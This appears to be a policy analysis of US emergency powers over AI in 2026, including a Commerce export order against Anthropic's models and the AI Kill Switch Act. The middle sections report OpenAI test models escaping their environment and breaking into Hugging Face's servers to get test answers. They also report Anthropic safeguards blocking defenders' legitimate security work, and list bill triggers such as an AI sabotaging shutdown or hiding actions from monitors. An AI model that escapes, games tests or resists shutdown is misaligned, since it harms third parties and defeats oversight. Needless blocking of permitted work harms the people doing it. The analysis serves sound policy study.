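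The damage to allies' trust may last longer than the shutdown. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation dependent on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that, a week before the letter, Trump had signed a memorandum saying that no company should be able to disable an AI system the US military depends on. Yet the administration then made Anthropic cut off allied governments in much the same way.

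If allies respond by moving to other models, the power becomes less useful, because an American official can shut down a model for foreign users only if those users rely on an American company. Some European governments and companies were already planning to leave American technology providers because they feared a "kill switch", so the June order would not be the only cause of later departures. But it gave them a good reason to leave. Early use can therefore weaken a power in a graver crisis even if Congress and the courts don't restrict it.

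In return, the government got better safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The company admits that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If attackers could get the same help from other models all along, the classifier did little to stop them.

Anthropic also committed to give officials earlier access to new models and safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work toward a voluntary industry-wide standard. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* presents these commitments as made in exchange for lifting the controls. Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had been testing models with the government for nearly two years. Earlier access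 also might not have prevented the June dispute, because officials had seen Fable before its release and the problem surfaced anyway.

An official weighing the same order would have put *a*, the harm averted now minus the harm the order does, at or below zero if she believed Anthropic's account. She could have decided against the order without any theory about saving powers. The case for it then rests mostly on *b*, the later harm it might prevent. The commitments count toward *b*, and so does a useful lesson about the power. Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information on users' nationality, so next time it might be able to cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans, although allies would still lose access.

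Officials might have achieved nearly as much by sending Anthropic the evidence with a written deadline of a few days to block the technique, and keeping the export controls in case it refused. They say they spent hours asking the company to cooperate before they issued the letter. But the letter came three days after the models' release, and the company says it received only verbal evidence. Waiting a few more days would have carried little risk if the flaw was as minor as Anthropic says, but more if it was as serious as Sacks says.

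### What happened to the export control power

Anthropic had sued twice over the supply chain designation, but it negotiated over this order instead of challenging it in court. HSF Kramer advises other companies to consider doing the same. Anthropic had strong reasons to settle quickly, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and a long shutdown of its best models would have hurt the sale.

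One customer, a legal technology company called Legion with staff in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23. It argued that access to a model over the internet is not an export, and that the order restricted informational materials. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the government can now argue that the case is moot, as it did in litigation over the travel mask mandate. A ruling on the merits would clarify whether later officials have this power. Without one, they can use it again and lift the order before a judge decides.

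Members of Congress complained but did not take the power away. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the government now made major policy through private letters to single companies. Pramila Jayapal, another Democrat, criticized the enforcement as ad hoc. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should be examining the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he did not think more regulation meant more national security. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said an "is informed" letter does not require such a review.

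In practice the power grew, because using it once seems to have made another company more willing to cooperate, at least for a while. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request. It did so without an export order, though it told the government that such reviews were not sustainable. Kessler later told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary review. Paulson had hoped his "bazooka" would have a similar effect without his having to use it.

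The OpenAI example is imperfect evidence because the company might have agreed to a limited release anyway. It knew that the administration had become worried about hacking, and it had its own reasons to stay on good terms. Bove describes Anthropic and the government as being in a fragile truce, and cooperation that depends on fear of a sudden shutdown may end if a court rules that the shutdown was unlawful.

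Congress has not since written the power into law or limited it. The remote access bill that the House passed in January would give Commerce a firmer legal basis for another order like the one in June. After an OpenAI model escaped its test environment in July, lawmakers also proposed new shutdown powers, including the AI Kill Switch Act. So after the June order, there was at least as much pressure to broaden or clarify the power as to narrow it.

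On this evidence, *D* was small for the export controls, and possibly negative. But less than six months have passed since the order, and the president's party has controlled both houses of Congress throughout. Congress took 22 months after Lehman's collapse to limit the Fed's emergency lending, and by then a different party held the White House.

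## The July 2026 OpenAI incident and the proposals for shutdown powers

Eleven days after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website where developers share AI models and data. The attack closely resembled the imaginary break-in that opened the argument for restraint, but it was over before anyone in government could have stopped it.

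### The break-in

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out that month, and a more capable prototype. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had weakened the safeguards that normally block help with hacking. It ran the models in a test environment that supposedly had no direct connection to the internet.

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls the July 2026 incident the first publicly verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved company's systems entirely on their own. The models began escaping around July 9. They inferred that Hugging Face's servers held the answers to their test and attacked the servers from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face's staff noticed and stopped the attack. OpenAI found signs of the escape only on July 18 or 19, more than a week after it began.

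Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own models were responsible. A week later, OpenAI added that the models had broken into four accounts on four online services. The models took data from Hugging Face, apparently to get a better test score rather than to do damage. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed. OpenAI has since deactivated the prototype.

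Safety measures also hindered the defenders. Hugging Face's staff first tried to fight the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but the models' safeguards blocked much of the work, so they switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anthropic had tightened Fable's safeguards to get the June export order lifted, and this may have made the problem worse.

### How the federal government responded

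The best-documented federal response is a letter from Congress. On July 31, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. In the letter, which House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) posted, they expressed concern that the models had overcome OpenAI's controls and that the company had apparently failed to detect this in real time. They did not threaten a subpoena or mention emergency powers.

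It is less clear what the executive branch did. Forlini wrote in late July that it was not publicly known whether or when Hugging Face had told the FBI, which declined to comment. Neither Forlini nor Covino and colleagues mention an emergency order against OpenAI, or quote an official on whether the government considered one. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying in September that we "always have something to stop them", but the remark is too vague to identify any power.

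Officials who take no visible action may be saving their powers for a worse crisis, but they may also be collecting facts, negotiating in private or paying little attention, so this silence is not proof of restraint.

They also had ordinary reasons not to issue an order. The attack had ended eight days before OpenAI's announcement. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, so withdrawing it would have cut off customers who had nothing to do with the test. Export controls would also have been a poor fit, because they govern who gets access to a technology, and the July incident came from OpenAI's own test. In the earlier calculation, *a* was probably below zero, because an order would have prevented little harm and caused some.

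The later harm that an order might have prevented, *b*, is harder to judge. An order to stop such tests until OpenAI could contain them might have prevented a worse escape. But none of the powers that officials have borrowed for AI obviously covers testing inside a company.

Officials also depended on the companies to tell them what had happened. According to Covino and colleagues, no federal rule requires developers to report incidents involving models they use internally, and this one probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, Illinois and New York. An official who saves a power for a worse crisis has to find out when that crisis has started, and the developer itself took more than a week to discover this incident. Covino and colleagues therefore recommend better reporting, better detection and better tools for defenders, but do not ask for a shutdown power.

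### The AI Kill Switch Act

Many lawmakers wanted a shutdown power. On July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The press release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as a response to both the OpenAI incident and the June order, for which Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law".

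However, the July incident cannot have started the drafting. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The June order is more likely to have prompted the bill, although Lieu may have had the idea before either event. If the order did prompt it, the bill is better evidence than it first appears that using an emergency power can lead lawmakers to write a clearer one.

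The bill would cover companies that offer an AI system to others, for example as a hosted service, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It would apply only if developing the system took computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. The Department of Homeland Security would run the scheme through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which would update these definitions every year.

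Before issuing an order, the homeland security secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and determine that at least one of four things had happened outside of testing:

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system did something its developer or operator did not intend, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
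- The system hid a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only one of the four triggers, the one on deaths and damage, requires harm. The loss-of-control trigger is very broad, because AI models often find shortcuts that their developers did not intend. One of the bill's examples is a system that disobeys instructions in a "high-stakes context", a phrase the bill does not define. On a literal reading, the secretary could probably find grounds to act against any large developer. But all four triggers apply only after something has happened, so the secretary could not act on a forecast of danger, however convincing.

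Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. The secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler steps:

1. slowing the system down, or limiting its users or computing power;
2. disabling one of its capabilities;
3. suspending it;
4. shutting it down;
5. moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

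Lieu's office says the bill would "establish" this graduated framework, but the text only requires the secretary to consider it. Any order would still have to be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out a total shutdown over something trivial.

A company that received an order would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, and notify users where it could. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but asking would not suspend the order. The secretary would then have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would have 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington.

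The bill sets no end date for an order. The Fed's 2020 programs and the CDC's orders expired unless officials extended them. Without such a limit, a model could stay offline for months while a court considered the case, and the company would have a much stronger reason to lobby for repeal. An automatic expiry after, say, two weeks would barely limit the government in a real emergency, because the secretary could issue a new order.

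Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an order, both after a hearing. At the higher rate, 25 days of fines would cost the smallest covered company a year's revenue from the system. The largest developers could afford to defy an order for longer, but the secretary could also ask the attorney general to sue.

### Would it have covered June or July?

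Lieu's office says the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents". It may in fact cover neither.

In June, Amazon's researchers got Fable to find software vulnerabilities. The model was pursuing the researchers' goal, nobody reported any deaths or large losses, and the work looks like structured testing. So the secretary would probably have had no basis for an order, and officials who wanted the models offline would have had to use export law again.

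The July attack began inside a test. An opinion article, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, points out that the bill exempts incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which is the situation that alarmed lawmakers. The bill's date may explain the exemption, since the drafters probably did not know about the attack. Lieu could reply that the test ended when the models got out, because the bill defines red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers would have had a credible argument that the exemption applied.

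The reporting deadline also allows long delays. A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. If OpenAI became aware on July 18, it could have waited until August 2, twenty days after the attack ended. It actually told the public within three days.

Congress could easily fix these gaps by ending the exemption when a system leaves its test environment and shortening the deadline to a day or two.

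### The Senate, Anthropic and California

Besides the House bill, *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) links to a Senate bill and to another House bill, from Representative Kean. The more important rivals have been a negotiation in the Senate, a draft from Anthropic and a plan in California.

Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions (Reuters (2026), *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring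 AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). They had published no text by mid-September, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. The draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

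California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill containing a kill switch in 2024 but revived the idea in September 2026 after a series of incidents (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The background section of the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that had worked to defeat security protocols and people who had apparently tried to make bioweapons with AI. The state's recommendations, published two months later, include independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

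| Proposal | What the government could stop | Who decides | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A system, after a covered incident | The homeland security secretary, with court review afterward | Introduced in the House in July |
| Senate draft | The release of an unsafe model | The government; the company could go to court | Talks stalled in September |
| Anthropic's draft | A model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | A court, on evidence from the government | Circulated in Congress |
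| California's recommendations | A dangerous system, in an emergency | The state | Published in November |

Anthropic's draft would in effect require restraint by law, because officials could use the power only against an imminent catastrophe. Neither Amazon's finding in June nor the theft of data in July comes close to that threshold. Opponents would have little reason to repeal a power that is limited to extreme cases and requires a judge's approval. But officials could not act early to stop a flaw from spreading to the next model, and the procedure would get its first real test during a catastrophe. A judge can act within hours when the evidence is clear, but in June the government had not put its evidence in writing.

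The Senate draft's power applies before release, so it would not have covered a prototype that OpenAI meant to keep in-house. California's plan comes closest to covering the July incident because its testing requirements would begin during training. The state could also act without waiting for Congress. But the plan is only a set of recommendations, Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and a company would almost certainly sue if one state ordered it to shut down a model used across the country.

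All four proposals also assume that somebody can carry out the order. Feldgoise and colleagues note that the model's developer may not be the company with technical control over a shutdown. They add that stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer noticing may take several kinds of shutdown at once. In July, an order to OpenAI would have dealt with the models on OpenAI's own computers. If an agent had copied itself to machines elsewhere, officials would also have had to send orders to whoever ran those machines.

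### Objections to a shutdown power

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would shut a system down, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. The House bill is clear about who would act and fairly clear about what they would shut off. The objection is strong on when a shutdown would be justified, because the loss-of-control trigger could apply so broadly.

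Frazier also worries that emergency powers will become normal before any emergency happens, and a vague trigger makes that more likely. People who want to save the power for a worse crisis should share this concern, because a secretary who could act against nearly any large developer would face pressure to do so after every embarrassing incident, and each order would create new opponents.

Lieu answers that the government needs "clear authority and process". He has a point, because the alternative to his bill is another hurried letter on doubtful legal grounds, like the one in June. The House bill would at least require a report to Congress, proportionate measures and a route to court. Limiting the loss-of-control trigger to cases of serious harm, or a serious risk of it, would address much of Frazier's objection and keep these safeguards.

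The CyberScoop article makes a different argument, that a mandatory kill switch is a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to exploit. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in that access mechanism the following year. The article concedes that the comparison is imperfect, since the chip endangered the secrecy of messages and a kill switch would endanger the availability of a service. But if banks, power grids and water systems come to rely on AI agents, an attacker who could trigger the switch could do great damage.

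*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner article by legal scholars, makes a similar argument. The scholars imagine an AI system that has taken down air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. They would rather lawmakers focus on testing, secure design and resilience.

The objection is weaker for hosted models than these critics suggest. Developers can already switch such models off, as Anthropic did within hours in June. Under the bill, developers would keep control of the switch and the government could order them to use it, whereas the Clipper Chip gave the government its own means of access. The risk would grow if CISA required new remote controls in software that runs on customers' own equipment. The bill requires the secretary to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure,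 and its provision for moving services to a backup could reduce that danger.

Lieu and Moran's announcement does not address the fear of a new weakness. Their supporters mostly argue that control will help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares shutdown systems to a car's brakes and says that developers who have them will win customers their rivals can't. CyberScoop's article predicts the opposite, that foreign governments will avoid American agents if American companies must be able to turn them off. Europe's angry reaction to the June order supports this prediction. A foreign hospital might well be reassured that a developer can stop a malfunctioning agent, but not that the US government can order the developer to do so.

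### What the polls asked

Public opinion seems to favor stronger controls, but the polls are weaker evidence of support for emergency orders than lawmakers imply. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring "this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability". The quoted words are the office's description, and its press release does not give the poll question. Voters who support requiring companies to be able to turn off their own systems might feel differently about letting a cabinet secretary turn off a product they use at work.

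Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll that Politico published in September, after the summer's incidents. Six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will "someday destroy humanity", and half said developers should pause. These answers suggest that people are worried enough to tolerate strong measures, but they do not show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind or whether people would put up with a shutdown lasting weeks.

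### Did the incidents wear out authority or build it?

So far, lawmakers have responded to the summer's events by proposing more authority, and have not taken any away. This gives little support to the claim that using a power in an early incident leads lawmakers to curtail it. The House bill's criticism of the awkward use of export law suggests that the June order made some members want a better tool.

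To estimate *D*, an official would also need to know how lawmakers react when the government holds back. The government visibly used a power in June, and no public account shows it using one in July. Comparing the two events doesn't show how lawmakers react to restraint, because the events came within weeks of each other, in the same Congress, and lawmakers reacted to both at once. Nobody can tell how much of the demand for shutdown powers came from the order, the attack, or a general fear of AI that was growing anyway.

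The Senate talks stalled within weeks of becoming public, and neither the House bill nor California's shutdown recommendation has become law. If the next incident comes this winter, officials will have the same doubtful powers they had in June.

Some of the proposals would also take authority away. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, so California could lose a shutdown power before ever using it, even if the bill strengthened the federal government. A new federal law could also weaken the older powers that officials now adapt to AI. If Congress said that the government may shut down a model only after certain incidents, a judge might be less willing to let Commerce shut one down through an export letter when no such incident had occurred. That would be reasonable if the new law covered the incidents that matter, but the gaps in the House bill show that Congress could easily leave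 some out.

The reaction may also be peculiar to the United States. Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The title suggests that a British switch would do little about systems built in America, which may be one reason. American lawmakers, by contrast, have authority over the companies whose models caused the alarm.

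## What the cases share and where they differ

Officials clearly held back in only two of these cases, Lehman Brothers and England, and people still dispute their motives in both. The table has separate entries for the CDC's two orders, and for the Pentagon's and the Commerce Department's actions against Anthropic, because officials had different reasons for each.

| Decision | What officials wanted to preserve | What they did | Reason they gave | Harm that followed | What became of the power |
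|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman, September 2008 | Possibly political support (disputed) | Held back, then rescued AIG the next day | The law did not allow a large enough loan (disputed) | A faster and wider panic | Congress banned rescues of single companies in 2010 |
| Fed lending, 2020 | Congress's trust in its lending | Acted widely | To keep credit flowing | Some losses, mainly on loans to mid-sized businesses | Congress barred it from reopening some programs; it used the power again in 2023 |
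| England, March 2020 | The public's patience (how much this mattered is disputed) | Delayed restrictions | People would tire of them too soon | Perhaps 23,000 deaths, on a contested model | Legal powers unchanged; most people kept complying |
| CDC eviction ban, August 2021 | None stated | Issued a new ban despite doubts that it was lawful | To slow the virus and gain time to pay rental aid | A Supreme Court opinion that judges can apply to other health orders | Lost, unless Congress passes a new law |
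| CDC travel masks, April 2022 | The CDC's legal authority | Appealed, but left the order suspended | To keep the authority for later crises | Probably little | An appeals court erased the ruling against it; the authority is still unclear |
| Label on Anthropic, early 2026 | None stated | Acted | Risk to the military's supply chain (disputed) | Less trust in later orders | A court suspended one of two designations |
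| Export order, June 2026 | None stated | Acted | A security flaw (its severity is disputed) | Customers and security teams lost the models for two to three weeks | Unchanged so far |
| OpenAI break-in, July 2026 | Unknown | Issued no public order | None | None known | Unchanged; lawmakers have proposed new powers |

Holding back turned out badly in both clear cases. The Fed still lost its power to rescue single companies, English officials gained little extra compliance, and both underestimated the harm that holding back would do.

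But these cases probably make restraint look worse than it is. Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so the best-documented examples of restraint are the ones that ended in disaster. If an official decides against an order and nothing terrible happens, nobody investigates, and often nobody outside her office knows she considered it.

Officials seem to have lost powers more because of what they used them for than how much they used them. Congress objected more to the AIG loan than to the Fed's far larger commercial paper program, and the courts stopped uses that stretched a law beyond its purpose. But a handful of decisions can't show whether using a power less helps officials keep it.

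### Does lighter use make curtailment less likely?

American governors provide a better test because all fifty used emergency powers against COVID-19, most within days of each other, and their legislatures then reacted very differently. Between January 2021 and May 2022, state legislators introduced 1,531 bills on public health authority, and 191 became law, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research. The resulting article, *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* (2023), counted 65 measures that reduced emergency authority and 17 that expanded it. In *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, Schwab counts 16 states, home to about 43 percent of the US population, that shifted emergency power from governors to legislatures.

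If using emergency powers lightly protects them, governors who issued milder orders should have lost less power. *Executive-Legislative Policymaking Under Crisis* (Birkhead, Harden and Windett, 2023) provides the best test of this. It combines 15 choices that governors made in 2020, such as whether to require masks and how long to close bars and gyms, into one measure of strictness. It then examines whether the legislature had passed a law limiting the governor's emergency powers, for each state and year from 2020 to 2022. The table gives the paper's estimates of how three factors changed the chance of such a law, in percentage points.

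| Factor | Democratic governors | Republican governors |
|---|---|---|
| Orders one standard deviation stricter, where the governor's party also controlled the legislature | −1 | +12 |
| Divided government | +40 | +28 |
| Orders within the range that the legislature lacked the votes to overturn | −30 | −2 |

Only the 40-point and 30-point differences are statistically significant, although the 12-point difference comes close. For Democratic governors, then, facing a Republican legislature mattered a great deal, while the strictness of their orders hardly mattered. For Republican governors whose own party controlled the legislature, stricter orders may have led to more limits, which would fit the case for restraint.

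The last row also gives restraint some support. To overturn a governor's order, a legislature may need enough votes to override a veto or, in some states, to end debate. Some orders are therefore safe even when most members dislike them. Legislatures were much less likely to limit the powers of Democratic governors who stayed within that safe range. But the range depended on the legislature, so the same business closure could be safe in one state and provoke a new law in another. The researchers put strictness and the safe range into the same model, so the safe range may also have absorbed some of the effect of strictness.

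The estimates are imprecise. For Democratic governors, orders one standard deviation stricter could plausibly have done anything from lowering the risk of a limiting law by 14 points to raising it by 12. The study therefore can't show whether *D* is above two or three points, which an official would need to know in the example of the AI break-in. Every governor acted, so the study compares heavy use with lighter use and doesn't show what would have happened to a governor who did nothing.

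Governors also had little chance of predicting the reaction. Their orders took effect in spring 2020, and legislatures responded later that year or in the next two years. By then vaccines had arrived, some states had held elections, and public opinion had polarized. Birkhead and colleagues think that lawmakers' aims had probably changed too.

*Factors limiting US public health emergency authority during COVID-19* (2023), which also covered all fifty states, likewise found that states where Republicans controlled the whole government were more likely to limit emergency health powers. States with more professional legislatures were less likely to do so. The study attributes the limits mainly to political competition between governors and legislatures, "rather than pushback against the COVID-19 public health response".

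That study points to unified Republican control, while Birkhead and colleagues point to divided government. The two findings are consistent if what mattered was a Republican legislature, whatever the governor's party. News reports from the time support this. According to The Fulcrum, one party controlled both branches in most of the first eight states to weaken their governors' powers. CSG Midwest's *A reset on the balance of powers* (2021) describes Republican legislatures in Indiana, North Dakota and Ohio acting against Republican governors.

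Case studies of ten states suggest how this happened. *Exploring Intra-State Tensions in Government Responses to COVID-19* (Federman and Curley, 2022) found that opponents of executive orders had at least some success in more than half of the states, usually where government was divided and the public applied pressure. In Michigan, after large protests, Republican lawmakers used a petition procedure that let them repeal an emergency powers law without the Democratic governor's signature. In Ohio, a conservative Republican legislature overrode the veto of a more moderate Republican governor. Hawaii and Nevada, where Democrats controlled both branches, had almost no conflict.

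For an official dealing with AI, *D* therefore probably depends more on who sits in the legislature than on how mild her order is. Party may matter less for AI than it did for COVID-19, though. Pandemic restrictions divided the parties sharply, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act has a Democratic and a Republican sponsor. If the parties do divide over AI, an order that both accepted at the time could still provoke a new law after the next election.

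### When other officials share the power

An official can also lose a power because somebody else used it heavily. Sanctions law, one of the powers officials might use on AI, nearly became an example of this in February 2026.

The law itself came out of an earlier curtailment of emergency powers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, presidents had used an older law to freeze foreign assets, restrict exports and put tariffs on all imports. Congressional committees then discovered that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than 40 years. Congress responded by placing new limits on presidents through the National Emergencies Act in 1976 and IEEPA, today's sanctions law, in 1977. So Congress does sometimes curtail heavily used emergency powers, but it can take decades.

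In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to impose tariffs. According to the American Society of International Law, the tariffs reached 25 percent on imports from Canada and Mexico and 145 percent on some Chinese goods, with a baseline of 10 percent for all trading partners. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the act does not authorize tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*).

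IEEPA lets the president investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit imports and exports, but it does not mention tariffs. The government argued that "regulate" covered them. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs* (2026), the Court replied that such a broad reading would make the other eight verbs redundant. It also distinguished regulating imports from taxing them, which the Constitution leaves to Congress. Three conservative justices, including Chief Justice John Roberts, joined the three liberals in the majority, so an official can't count on judges being as partisan as state legislatures were.

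The ruling took away very little that would help in an AI emergency. The president can still use the act to block, prohibit or restrict certain foreign-related transactions, as National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds IEEPA Does Not Authorize Presidential Tariffs* (2026) explains. An official might use that power to freeze a foreign developer's American assets, or to stop an American company from serving a foreign hacking group. It would be hard to use in a purely domestic incident, but that was also true before the ruling.

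The exemption for "informational materials" is a more serious obstacle, because it may cover a model's answers. ASU College of Law notes that it also supports free-speech challenges to American sanctions on the International Criminal Court. Those challenges have nothing to do with AI, but they could affect how far sanctions law applies to AI services.

The tariff ruling might also affect powers outside sanctions law. A judge who took the same approach to the June export order would look for clear language that makes remote use of a model an "export", and might not find it. But export controls rest on a different statute, so the ruling may not affect them.

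When one official uses a power heavily, the harm to other officials depends on what the court or legislature then restricts. The tariff ruling removed one use of IEEPA and did not affect the listed ones, whereas the eviction ruling may weaken other CDC orders.

The case for restraint by a single official is weaker when she shares a power with others. She bears all the downsides of holding back, while everyone who shares the power benefits, and any of them can undo her restraint. For example, the energy and interior secretaries can use the Defense Production Act in ways that turn Congress against it, however careful AI officials have been. But sharing a power also means that an official who stretches it harms people who had no say in her decision. She should count their loss as well as her own, but she has little reason to do so unless somebody makes her.

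The White House could require departments to get approval from a single office before using a shared power in an unusual way. That would add hours or days to each decision, and it would not bind the next president. A statute written for AI would solve more of the problem, because a dispute over tariffs or coal plants could not damage a power that applies only to AI models.

### How AI differs from banks and epidemics

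Officials may have less warning in an AI crisis than in a financial one. In 2008 they had six months after the rescue of Bear Stearns to study Lehman. In July 2026 OpenAI itself did not notice that its models had escaped until their three-day attack was over. Banks can also fail in a weekend, so the two kinds of crisis differ less in speed than in how early officials can see them coming.

Officials depend largely on companies for information about AI incidents, because private companies control most of the relevant data on AI capabilities and failures (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*). Governments have begun to set reporting deadlines, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares. California gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk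 of death or serious injury, and New York gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. An attack like the one in July, which stole data and hurt nobody, could be over before a report was due, even if the developer noticed it at once. Saving a power for such an attack is of little use unless officials learn of the attack sooner.

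The small number of leading AI companies makes orders easier to carry out. England needed tens of millions of people to stay at home, whereas the Commerce Department needed one company, Anthropic, to switch off two models, which it did within hours. The research on false alarms and fatigue therefore matters less for AI than legal authority does. But a large company can hire lawyers and lobbyists, and a shutdown cuts off all its customers at once. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a simultaneous failure at several major AI providers could disrupt banking, healthcare and food distribution. A broad shutdown order could cause similar disruption on a smaller scale.

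Some AI harms may be impossible to undo. The Fed recovered most of its emergency loans, and Anthropic's customers got their models back, but once a model's weights have spread across the internet, a power to shut it down is of very little use. In the earlier calculation, this lowers *A*, the harm that the saved power would avert later, and raises *b*, the later harm that acting now prevents. But a flaw in a model that runs only on its developer's computers is usually reversible, so officials can wait a few days for better evidence.

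They may need those days because people disagree about the facts. Officials argued about the value of Lehman's assets and the number of infections in England. New data changed SAGE's view within days in England, but the government and Anthropic never agreed on how serious Amazon's finding was, and they had no shared test for how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do.

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to define in advance what triggers a crisis response, and to give AI safety institutes formal duties in a crisis instead of a purely advisory role. From the financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and COVID-19, they conclude that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. Officials can build all of these without issuing emergency orders.

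### Options between full use and restraint

**Voluntary requests** can be made quickly because they need no legal finding. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in June, reportedly because the government asked. But officials lose the time they spend waiting for an answer, as they did over Lehman's last weekend. A request works better with a deadline of hours or days and an order ready in case it fails. Requests also leave no order for a court to review, so a company that gives in to a doubtful threat never finds out whether the government could have carried it out.

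**Narrow orders** have better support from the cases. An order should restrict as little as possible, on grounds that would apply to any company, because lawmakers have objected both to rescues of single companies and to the June letter to Anthropic. In June, for example, officials could have required Anthropic to block the technique that Amazon had found. The finding that governors were safer when they stayed within what their legislatures would tolerate also favors modest orders.

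Writing a narrow order takes technical knowledge that officials may not have time to acquire in a fast incident. The company also has to be able to carry the order out, which Anthropic could not do in June without shutting out Americans too. Companies and officials can do much of this work beforehand.

**Graded response levels** spare officials from having to choose between a shutdown and nothing. China's emergency planning is a useful example. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

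1. prevention and preparedness
2. monitoring and early warning
3. response and rescue
4. recovery and reconstruction

Officials have used this system for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automated, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. The phases set out what to do before, during and after an emergency, and the severity levels let officials match the response to the harm.

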